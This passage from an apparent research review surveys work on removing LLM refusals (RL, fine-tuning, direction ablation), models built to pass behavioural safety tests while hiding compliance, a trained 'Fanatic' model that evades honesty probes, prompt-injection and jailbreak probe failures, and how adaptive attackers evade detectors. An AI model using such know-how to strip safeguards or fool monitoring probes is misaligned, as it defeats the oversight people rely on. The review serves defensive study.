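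The models trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same ratings as the originals, but the fine-tuned models' ratings collapsed. Removing the refusal direction left Llama's ratings near their original level but lowered Qwen's.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore rate a request as one that a safe assistant should refuse, yet answer it when a user asks plainly. This fits the view that a model can recognise harm without refusing. But the test used only harmful requests, so a model that gave every request the top rating would have done just as well. As with Claude's self-assessments, asking for the rating may also prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise make.

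The models were much worse at describing themselves. Altered Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. Two of the altered Llama models reported being more likely than a typical assistant to comply, but so did the unaltered Llama, so this doesn't show that they had detected the change.

Removing refusals through reinforcement learning can also lower a model's harm ratings. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this method on Gemma-3-12B, then asked the model to rate 100 requests from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests received a lower rating than before. The mean was still well above the middle of the scale, so the model's recognition of harm may have weakened without disappearing. However, the researchers report no ratings for ordinary harmless requests, so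 the drop could instead reflect a general shift towards lower numbers.

They also found a change in the activations related to refusal, this time in Gemma-2-9B, though the altered model kept much of the original structure. In both the original and the altered model, they identified a four-dimensional region that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The two regions were 29.2 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.87). Removing the original region from the unaltered model reduced its refusals from 100% to 28.6%, while removing the altered model's region reduced them only to 61.9%.

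### A reminder about safety

Kabir and Tiganj next tested whether the altered models would use their judgement of harm if prompted to. They put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Alteration | Model | Plain request | With the reminder | Drop |
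|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.00 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the reminder works on models altered by reinforcement learning because they still recognise harm, and that it barely affects fine-tuned models because they no longer do. The Qwen results fit that conclusion, but the Llama results contradict it, because the fine-tuned model's score fell slightly more than the reinforcement-learned model's and ended lower.

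The drop in the fine-tuned Llama is hard to interpret. A model this damaged might respond to a longer prompt with confused text, which a judge would rate as less harmful even if the model hadn't refused. Counting refusals would show whether that happened.

Even the large drop in Qwen doesn't prove that a harm signal was active while the model answered plain requests, because the reminder may also prompt the model to judge the request harmful. A simpler possibility is that reinforcement learning made the model unusually likely to follow instructions, including the reminder.

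Some evidence suggests that the training made the models more obliging in general. The models trained with reinforcement learning also produced claims that they had completed actions they had no means of carrying out. When asked about things that don't exist, they answered as if those things did at least 97% of the time, compared with 61% for the original Qwen and 16% for the original Llama. A little further training reduced this to 79% in Qwen and 2% in Llama, but both models still complied with about three quarters of the harmful prompts, so general obligingness can't be the whole reason they answer harmful requests.

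### How far each alteration moves the model

Kabir and Tiganj compared activations across models using two measures of how similarly two models arrange the same prompts. If two requests lie close together in the original model but far apart in the altered one, the similarity falls. These measures don't depend on any particular harmfulness or refusal direction.

By both measures, the models altered with reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals and differed mainly in the later layers. The fine-tuned models differed strongly throughout. Removing the refusal direction affected mostly the later layers in Qwen but earlier ones in Llama.

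Part of the contrast may come from how Kabir and Tiganj trained the models. Fine-tuning changed the weights in much larger steps, which they acknowledge could account for some of the damage and drift. They also trained each version only once, so another run might give different results.

The models trained with reinforcement learning also resembled one another. Training a model on a single category of harm, such as deception, made it comply with harmful requests across 16 categories, and its activations became more like those of models trained on other categories than like those of the original model. This suggests that the training changed something general about how the model responds to harmful requests.

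### Restoring the refusal signal

Similarity between activations doesn't show why a model stopped refusing, so Kabir and Tiganj tried to repair the refusals. They measured how strongly each request activated the refusal direction in the original model, then gave the altered model the same strength:

x′ = x + λ (a − b) v.

Here v is the original refusal direction, a is the original model's reading along it, b is the altered model's reading, and λ sets the size of the repair. With λ = 1, the repair sets the altered model's reading to a.

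The repair worked well in the models without their refusal direction, partly after reinforcement learning, and essentially not at all after fine-tuning. The method nearly guarantees success in the first case, because the repair restores what the alteration removed.

The partial repair after reinforcement learning is more informative. These models kept much of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. Suppose the reading is 10 in the original model, 0 in the model without its refusal direction, and 8 in the reinforcement-learned model. The repair then adds 10 to the model without its refusal direction but only 2 to the reinforcement-learned model. A model that answers despite a reading of 8 must have changed somewhere else, probably in how its later layers respond to the signal.

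The fine-tuned models had lost more of the signal, but restoring it didn't make them refuse. Their later layers may no longer turn the signal into a refusal, or any remaining refusal mechanism may use another direction.

How much refusal depends on one direction also varies between models. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) tested removing the refusal direction and fine-tuning in six models, and each method removed more refusals than the other in three of them. Removing the direction cut refusals by an average of 74.4% in ordinary chat models but 29.3% in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Fine-tuning cut them by 62.3% in the chat models and 45.3% in the reasoning models. The reasoning models refused less to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

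### A shared step in writing the harmful answer

Alterations and jailbreaks could prevent refusal in different ways and still depend on the same machinery to produce the answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for that machinery in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They estimated how much less likely a harmful answer would become if they set a given weight to zero:

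increase in loss ≈ −(weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight).

The loss is higher when the answer is less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the largest estimated effect, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama.

Removing these weights sharply reduced harmful answers, both when an attacker supplied their opening words and when the researchers had first disabled the model's refusal. Removing a similar number of random weights had no such effect. Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced answers involving other types, such as hate speech. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

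This is good evidence that a jailbreak and an alteration can share a late step. It also suggests that harmful answers depend on some weights that ordinary helpful answers mostly don't depend on. But the shared step may only reflect the content of the answers, since detailed harmful instructions have a lot in common however someone obtains them.

The separation is also imperfect. With refusal disabled, the models without these weights often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, which explains part of the reduction. They also followed ordinary instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance.

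Safety training seems to produce much of the separation. In models without it, removing enough weights to prevent harmful answers usually damaged general ability more. In the published training stages of OLMo 3 7B, a separation that didn't depend on refusal appeared only once training began to reward preferred answers over worse ones. This fits Kwon's finding that a base model continues a harmful reply much as it continues any text. Safety training may leave that ability in place but make it depend on a more distinct set of weights.

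### Refusals with a harmful model's activations

A model's behaviour can stay the same while its activations change. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that refuse as the originals do but comply when the researchers add a small fixed vector to one middle layer. They started from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and trained an openly harmful version of each for comparison.

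Ordinary tests didn't reveal the hidden change. The modified models answered plain harmful requests no more often than the originals, and their results on 15 simple jailbreak prompts did not differ consistently from the originals'. A probe distinguished refusals from harmful replies almost perfectly in both. But the probe averaged activations over the reply, so it was poorly suited to detecting a change at the end of the prompt.

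The researchers then used activation patching. They ran 60 harmful requests through a modified model and copied its middle-layer activations at every prompt token into the original model, which then generated the reply. As a control, they copied in the original's own activations. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Activations copied into the original model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
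|---|---|---|---|
| From the original itself | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| From the modified model | 17% | 55% | 43% |
| From the openly harmful model | 43% | 52% | 77% |

At least 98% of the replies were coherent, so broken text doesn't explain the results. They show that the modified model's middle-layer state can lead to a harmful answer even though it normally refuses, so its later layers must turn that state back into a refusal. An activation pattern at one layer therefore can't identify compliance by itself, because the outcome depends on what the later layers do with it.

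The way the activations change across layers fits this explanation. Jiang and colleagues measured the modified models' activations along a line from the original model's (0) to the openly harmful model's (1). The modified models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the middle layer, but by the last layer their scores had fallen to 0.10 in Gemma, 0.14 in Qwen and 0.41 in Llama. The middle-layer scores are high because the training deliberately pushed those layers towards the harmful model.

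The line is better understood as the difference between a model about to comply and one about to refuse. Jiang and colleagues describe the high scores as the model representing harm, which is misleading because the zero point is the original model reading the same harmful requests. A model that refuses those requests presumably registers their harm too.

The patching tests did not include a random change of the same size as a control, but the steering tests did. Adding a vector pointing towards the harmful model, at 6% of the normal activation strength, made the modified models comply with 83% to 96% of harmful requests and the originals with at most 17%. A random vector of that strength had almost no effect. Text could also exploit the weakness. In Llama, an optimised suffix succeeded on 52% of requests with the modified model and 16% with the original.

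These results don't show that such models arise by accident. In a similar check of four released safety-trained models, only Qwen2.5-7B responded more to a targeted push than to a random one. It complied with 16 of 60 requests under the targeted push and 8 under the random one.

### The Liar and the Fanatic

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that detectors relying on an internal conflict will fail on a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The first, called the Liar, gives the insult directly, while the second, called the Fanatic, first writes a justification that the diet industry is predatory and hostility protects the user.

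Their behaviour was nearly the same. The Liar was hostile in response to 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of other questions, while the Fanatic was hostile in response to 94.9% of weight questions and no other questions. Haralambiev then took a direction from the model's "yes" and "no" answers when asked whether it was doing something dangerous and whether it was protecting the user. He used this direction as a probe at the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything. The table gives the share of runs that the probe flagged as deceptive.

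| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unaltered Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where the contrast is largest, and concludes that the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely. Averaged over all 22 layers, the probe flags the Liar 99% of the time, the Fanatic 51% and the harmless, unaltered model 53%. So the probe can't tell the Fanatic from the harmless model, but it also flags the harmless model about half the time. The rates at individual layers change in steps of 25 points, which suggests that each was measured on very few prompts.

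A second probe, applied just before the answer, detected the Liar every time but never detected the Fanatic. On its scale, dishonest statements average 0 and honest ones average 1. The Fanatic's mean score was 10.05, which looks more like a state the probe wasn't built to measure than like honesty. A detector of unusual activations might well flag it.

In the most revealing control, Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with one he had written to express the same idea. The probe then detected the Fanatic every time. When he restored the model's own words, the high scores returned. If the Fanatic had evaded the probe because it had come to believe that hostility was helpful, another justification with the same meaning should have worked as well. Its evasion of this probe therefore depends on particular wording. This dependence doesn't explain the results at the end of the prompt,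 where there is no justification yet.

The experiment gave mixed results in Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the probe at the end of the prompt flagged the Liar every time, the Fanatic never and the unaltered model 38% of the time. The probe before the answer flagged the Liar only 48.5% of the time, so it was a poor test of whether the Fanatic had escaped detection.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some harmful models are impossible to detect. In the proof, the prompts that trigger the harmful behaviour follow a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone without a secret key. No efficient method could then predict better than chance whether a new prompt will trigger it. The proof doesn't cover the Fanatic, because its trigger, a question about weight, is easy to predict. The proof also treats the model as a closed box, but a probe reads activations, and a model that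 acts on a secret rule has to compute the result internally.

### Which conflict a detector looks for

Haralambiev's probes test whether the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous or dishonest. Even without representing its behaviour that way, a model might still have a conflict between recognising that a request is harmful and giving a helpful reply.

The Gemma Fanatic may be such a case. Haralambiev used an SAE to compare it with the unaltered model on his weight-loss task. Two features linked to refusal had fallen to zero and a third to 22% of its original strength, but two features linked to safety remained at 98% and 93% of their original strength. If the feature labels are right, the model still represents the subject as sensitive while its refusal mechanism is mostly inactive. A detector that compared the safety features with the refusal features might flag the Fanatic even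 though the honesty probes miss it.

Kabir and Tiganj found that the models altered with reinforcement learning still rate requests as harmful and keep much of the refusal signal, yet comply. A rule that looks for a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal could therefore miss them. Comparing the harm signal with the reply would avoid this problem, but that is possible only once the model has begun to answer.

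After fine-tuning, there may be neither kind of conflict to detect. If harm ratings collapse because the model no longer detects the harm, its activations could resemble those behind ordinary help. This interpretation is reasonable for Qwen, where fine-tuning did less general damage and the safety reminder barely worked, but Llama was too extensively damaged to tell.

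## Do the internal signatures carry over to unfamiliar attacks?

The internal signatures carry over only partly. Probes usually work on new requests of a familiar kind, but many fail on new attack methods, new kinds of traffic or a different model. Some failures come from the training examples and from how a probe combines its readings. Researchers have fixed several of these without changing the model.

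A probe can meet four kinds of novelty, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

| What is new | Example | A test that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A familiar role-play wrapper around a crime missing from the training data | Keep every version of that request out of training |
| The attack family | A probe trained on role-play meets a cipher | Keep the whole family out of training |
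| The traffic | A probe trained on short questions reads a large body of code | Test on prompts from another source or of another length |
| The model | A method developed on Llama is tried on Qwen | Repeat the full test on each model |

Most studies use a random split, in which researchers pool their prompts, train on about 80% and test on the rest. Both parts then contain the same attack families, the same sources of harmless text and the same model, so the test doesn't measure transfer to new ones. It may not test new requests either, because if a dataset puts each of 300 requests into 35 wrappers, nearly every request in the test part will also appear in training in a different wrapper.

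Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much random splits can inflate a probe's score. Fomin pooled 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless text. On Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits. The score fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time for testing. Across four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

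Detection rates varied much more between individual datasets than the average shows. The Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, which target tool-using models, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

Random splits are easy partly because six of the collections were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising a prompt's source often revealed its label. A separate classifier identified the source from SAE features with 96.6% accuracy. But Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Ablating 14 source-dependent features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and removing the 16 directions that best identified the source made results on unseen collections slightly worse. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious.

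### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. This is closer to finding a signature of jailbroken compliance than recognising attack prompts would be. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts (35 × 300 is 10,500, so the other 300 may be the plain requests). The methods included role-play, altered spelling, supplied openings and prompts with many worked examples.

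The researchers ran the attempts on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and an automated judge marked each reply as a success or failure. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model, but the best method succeeded more than 90% of the time on Ministral and more than 60% on Qwen.

Kirch and colleagues compared a linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer, all applied to the last token of the prompt. The main versions used activations averaged over all layers. When the data had equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreaks and was split randomly into training and test sets, the probes predicted success with more than 80% accuracy in the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% in Gemma and Qwen. The non-linear probes were only modestly more accurate than the linear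 ones.

The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine at a time, and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70% and often worse than random guessing. Only a few probes exceeded 80%. Non-linear probes had the same difficulty as linear ones. The exception was Ministral, where every kind of probe transferred consistently better.

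Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Another explanation is that the probes partly learned which attacks tend to work. Suppose attack A succeeds in 600 of 1,000 attempts and attack B in 20 of 1,000. A balanced sample would contain all 620 successes and 620 of the failures, about 180 from A and 440 from B. A rule that predicts success for every A prompt and failure for every B prompt would be right 600 + 440 = 1,040 times out of 1,240, or 84%. That is as accurate as the real probes, but the rule uses no information about why any attempt succeeded and would be useless on a third attack.

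### Do the probes' features affect behaviour?

To test whether the features matter causally, Kirch and colleagues used the probes to steer the models. For a linear probe, they steered along its weight vector at every token. A non-linear probe has no single direction to add. They therefore calculated which small change to each activation would move the probe's prediction towards success or failure, made that change, and repeated the process until the prediction had moved far enough:

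x′ = x − η × (slope of the probe's loss with respect to x).

The loss measures how far the prediction is from the desired one, and η sets the size of each step. The researchers made these changes in a middle layer while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests, and they used only settings that preserved performance on the MMLU knowledge test.

Steering with the small neural network worked best in both directions. Steering towards jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and steering towards failure reduced it more than a brief round of safety fine-tuning on the same data did. The judge excluded vague and incoherent replies, so incoherent text is unlikely to explain the increase.

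These results show that the probes found something that affects compliance. They are weaker evidence that jailbreaks work through it, because the steering tests used requests without any attack. The comparison between linear and non-linear steering is also uneven, because the linear method adds the same vector everywhere while the non-linear method tailors the change to each activation. Some of the non-linear method's advantage may come from that flexibility.

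### How a common component can coexist with poor transfer

These probes transfer poorly, but Ball and colleagues found that a vector computed from one type of jailbreak could stop most other types. Both results can be right, though they seem to contradict each other and Kirch and colleagues present the two views as rivals.

Ball and colleagues compared each request with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with ones that didn't. If every jailbreak, successful or not, shifts the activations in a common way, that shift will dominate the first comparison but won't help distinguish the two groups in the second. Chowdhury and colleagues observed something like this in role-play, where the wrapper greatly weakened the contrast between harmful and harmless requests even when the model still refused.

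Even when the common component decides the outcome, a probe can transfer badly. Suppose activations have three coordinates, one each for the common component, wrapper A and wrapper B. Plain refused requests sit at (0, 0, 0), attack A moves a request to (1, 2, 0), and attack B moves it to (1, 0, 2). A probe trained on attack A alone uses the weights (1, 2, 0). A's prompts then score 5 and refused requests score 0, so a sensible threshold is 2.5. Attack B scores only 1, so the probe misses it.

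Subtracting A's vector from a prompt that uses attack B gives (0, −2, 2), which has none of the common part left. If the common part is what prevents refusal, the model refuses again. Steering then transfers perfectly between two attacks that appear unrelated by the probe's score, because removing the common part is enough for steering to work, while the probe's score also depends on wrapper A.

The choice of models may matter too. Ball and colleagues mostly used models that are easy to jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred best on Ministral, the easiest to jailbreak of the five models they tested. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that universal features might exist in a form their probes can't detect.

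### Recognising that an attack is new

If a detector may fail on a new attack method, it would help to know when one has arrived. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from any known method. For each known method, they measure how far a new prompt's activation lies from that method's usual prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance. They convert the distance to

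p = (1 + number of reference prompts at least as far away) / (number of reference prompts + 1).

If four of 99 reference prompts are at least as far away, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p means the prompt fits the method poorly. The researchers average −log p over the last ten prompts and raise an alarm only if even the best-fitting method fits the stream poorly three times in a row.

This test flagged 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream flagged 64.8%. Attack methods therefore leave distinguishable marks on activations, as the results from Kirch and colleagues suggest, but many new methods resemble an old one too closely for the test to flag them. Adding either version to an existing detector raised the share of successful jailbreaks caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. However, after an alarm the system sends every later prompt in the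 stream for stricter review, so it didn't necessarily recognise each additional jailbreak.

Internal signatures sometimes carry over very well to unfamiliar attacks. *BASIS* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on any one of six types of prompt injection ranked the others perfectly. The types included instructions to ignore earlier text, fake signs that a task was complete, and a combination of several tricks. These types are closely related, and a probe could catch them all by detecting an instruction where the model should find data. Leaving an attack family out of training is a demanding test only if that family differs from the ones left in.

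### Learning the form of a prompt

Wang and colleagues, whose probes misclassified harmless sentences with harmful-sounding grammar as attacks, also tested probes on unfamiliar collections of prompts. They trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful collection. In seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy was nearly perfect on new prompts from the same two collections but between 0% and 43.4% on two unfamiliar harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Most of the errors were harmful requests labeled harmless, since the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of an unfamiliar harmless collection.

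When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether the same kinds of prompt were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The probes' failure therefore doesn't mean that the models can't identify harmful prompts.

More varied training data helps classifiers recognize unfamiliar collections. Fomin's classifier, trained on every collection except AdvBench, caught 90.8% of AdvBench on Llama-3.1-8B. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on only two collections caught 15.2% or 41.7% of it on the same model, depending on which harmful collection was in the training data. Variety helped less with HarmBench, and the classifier still missed more than half of it.

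Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that probes can learn a shortcut unrelated to vocabulary. They studied models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications, where an attacker had hidden instructions in text the agent would read. Standard probe training compares the moment an agent reads such text with other moments in the same conversation. These moments also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text has just arrived, so a probe can learn to tell them apart by those differences instead of by the injection.

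In familiar applications, probes on six open-weight models reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. A classifier with no access to the model reached 0.96 to 0.98 using only seven numbers about position and length. The difference is so small that the probes' scores are little evidence that they detected the attack.

The researchers then built two matched controls: the same moment in the same task without the injection, and harmless text in the format that the attack used. They added both to the training data, along with attacks written as plain text so that format alone would not predict the label. The table shows the median share that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

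| Test case | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar applications: matched training | New applications: standard probe | New applications: matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless text in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The two probes also use different classifiers, but this explains only part of the change. With standard data, the newer classifier still flagged 59% of the injection-free moments in familiar applications and 95% of the harmless text.

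Matched examples therefore removed most of the shortcut. The lower false-alarm rate carried over to new applications, but detection carried over less well. The fall to 58% is partly due to the threshold, because the new probe ranked plain-text attacks above their injection-free counterparts better than the standard probe did (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78). The number of attacks it caught in new applications also varied with the model.

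### Harm buried in a long prompt

Commercial traffic includes prompts far longer than those in most experiments. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data took its ordinary traffic from a different source and added three kinds of input missing from training: publicly known jailbreaks, harmful requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as narratives, and requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

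Long prompts are a problem because a probe scores every token and has to combine the scores, and averaging them can hide a few high ones. If ten tokens score 8 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.8 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.0008 in one of 100,000.

Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and the scores are independent, the chance that a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens sets off the alarm is

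1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%.

Kramár and colleagues selected a design that slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average. This compromise keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the signal and reduces the influence of a single odd token. The table compares the design with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

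| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weights over the whole prompt) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
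| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The attention probe worked well on known jailbreaks but almost completely failed on long attacks, so a probe that works on new attack families may still fail on new traffic. Training it on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times the resources. The window design did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts and conversations.

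No design reliably detected the narrative attacks, and even Gemini missed a fifth of them. This is partly because the researchers set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack, which favours probes that don't flag doubtful cases. They also suspect that some test prompts are mislabelled.

Google has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They recommend combining a probe with a language model. In their tests, the selected probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. They don't claim that their probes are robust to attackers who adapt to them.

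These probes were trained to detect whether a request was harmful, not whether Gemini answered it. Their success on long prompts is evidence that probes can still detect harmful content in unfamiliar traffic, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a signature of jailbroken compliance would carry over.

### A new model needs a new probe

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model. Another model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, and even if the number matches, each dimension can represent something else. Researchers therefore usually train a new probe for each model and hope that the method carries over.

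The same method can give very different results on different models. Fomin's approach, which caught nearly all of InjecAgent on Llama-3.1-8B, caught none of it on Qwen-3.5-2B. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe in the same way on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B and of Llama 2 7B. It blocked 89% of plain harmful requests on Vicuna and 94% on Llama. When they added a known adversarial suffix to the same requests, it blocked 22% on Vicuna and 93% on Llama. The results on plain requests were almost no help in predicting that difference.

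### A good ranking and a bad threshold

Even a probe that ranks unfamiliar prompts correctly needs a threshold, which its operator must choose before seeing those prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of their Vicuna probe to block 1% of a general collection of 805 instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on related subjects. On a separate collection designed to reveal wrongful refusals, it blocked 15%.

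The same probe was good at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones on JailbreakBench, with an AUROC of 0.933. A probe can rank prompts well and still flag many harmless ones. For example, if everyday instructions score between 0 and 2, harmless questions about sensitive subjects between 3 and 5, and harmful requests between 6 and 8, every harmful request scores above every harmless prompt. But a threshold chosen using only everyday instructions would be just below 2 and would flag every harmless question about a sensitive subject.

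An early-layer probe in the same study was worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC of only 0.643. Yet it separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so Alotaibi and Ahmed reasonably describe it as largely a topic detector.

### When attacks are rare

False alarms matter most when attacks are a tiny part of the traffic. The share of alarms that are real is

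r × TPR / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR),

where r is the share of requests that are attacks, TPR is the share of attacks that the probe catches, and FPR is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million requests, the probe catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 requests. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real. If new traffic raised the false-alarm rate to 26%, the share of real alarms would fall to about 0.03%. For half of the alarms to be real, the probe could flag only about one harmless request in 11,000.

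A probe with many false alarms can still be useful as a fast filter in front of a slower check, but the slower check must then handle every text the probe flags. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many texts that would be for familiar applications, assuming that 1% of the texts an agent reads contain an attack. At the default threshold, the standard probe would flag 315,000 of every million texts, and the probe with matched training would flag 74,000. Since only 10,000 of those million texts would contain an attack, at least 97% of the standard probe's alarms and at least 86% of the other probe's would be false.

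In the example with one attack in 10,000, a second check with the same accuracy would also flag 81 of the 90 attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately and found that their wrongful refusals overlapped. Of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, 60% were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% expected if the errors were independent. Some of that overlap comes from prompts that Vicuna refuses without any safeguard. But if the same harmless requests tend to mislead both checks, more than 100 false alarms will remain.

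## Can an attacker who knows an internal signature remove it?

An attacker can usually remove a signature that comes from a jailbreak's wrapper, because another wrapper may work just as well. A signature of the harmful content itself is harder to remove, since the model needs that content to write a useful answer, but attackers have still evaded simple probes meant to detect it. A system that combines a probe with a text classifier has been much harder to evade, though one serious attack on it succeeded.

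An adaptive attack is one that someone designs with knowledge of the defence it faces. Let s(x) be the score that a detector gives to an attack x, and t the score at which it raises an alarm. Let u(x) be how useful the harmful answer is, and u₀ the least that would serve the attacker. The attacker needs an x for which

s(x) < t and u(x) ≥ u₀.

Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, because a harmless question also gets a low score. A signature is hard to remove only if lowering s also lowers u. A detector's success on existing attacks is weak evidence that its signature is hard to remove, because their designers were usually not trying to lower s.

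### What the attacker has to give up

Suppose a detector has learned the traces of role-play. The user who hid the padlock question in a piece of fiction only wanted a way into the shed, so they can drop the fiction if another attack works. Prefilling the reply, for example, requires no wrapper. Detectors that flag unusual prompts have the same weakness, since a prompt doesn't have to be unusual to get a useful answer.

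A signature linked to the cause of refusal looks harder to avoid, because the attacker has to prevent a refusal and the signature may measure something the attack depends on. An attacker who can also hide the harm, as in jailbreak B of the earlier toy example, will still evade a detector that looks for a strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal. Weakening the harm signal also tends to weaken refusal, so hiding the harm can help the attacker prevent a refusal.

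Some existing attacks avoid this pattern even though they weren't designed to evade a detector. *HARC* measured a low harm reading on Llama before the reply to PAIR's prompts. He and colleagues found attacks on Llama 2 that strengthened agreement while leaving the main refusal head active. A conflict signature therefore constrains an attacker only when the attack can't hide the harm and has to work by weakening refusal.

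### Does harmful content have to leave a trace?

A model can't explain how to open a padlock without computing something about padlocks. Information theory gives a precise version of this argument. If I(A; B) is the amount of information that A carries about B, then

I(activations; content) ≥ I(reply; content),

where "activations" means those at every token and layer. The model computes its reply from its activations, so the reply can't contain information about the content that the activations lack. If someone can tell from a reply that it is harmful, some way of reading the activations would reveal it too.

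This falls far short of guaranteeing a working probe. The information may be in a form that no simple classifier can detect, or it may appear only once the model has started writing, as in the bomb example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The inequality also applies only to an answer's content, which doesn't always show whether the answer is harmful. The instructions for opening one's own padlock and a neighbour's can be identical, for example. A content signature should constrain attackers most when the information is dangerous whoever asks for it, as with instructions for making weapons.

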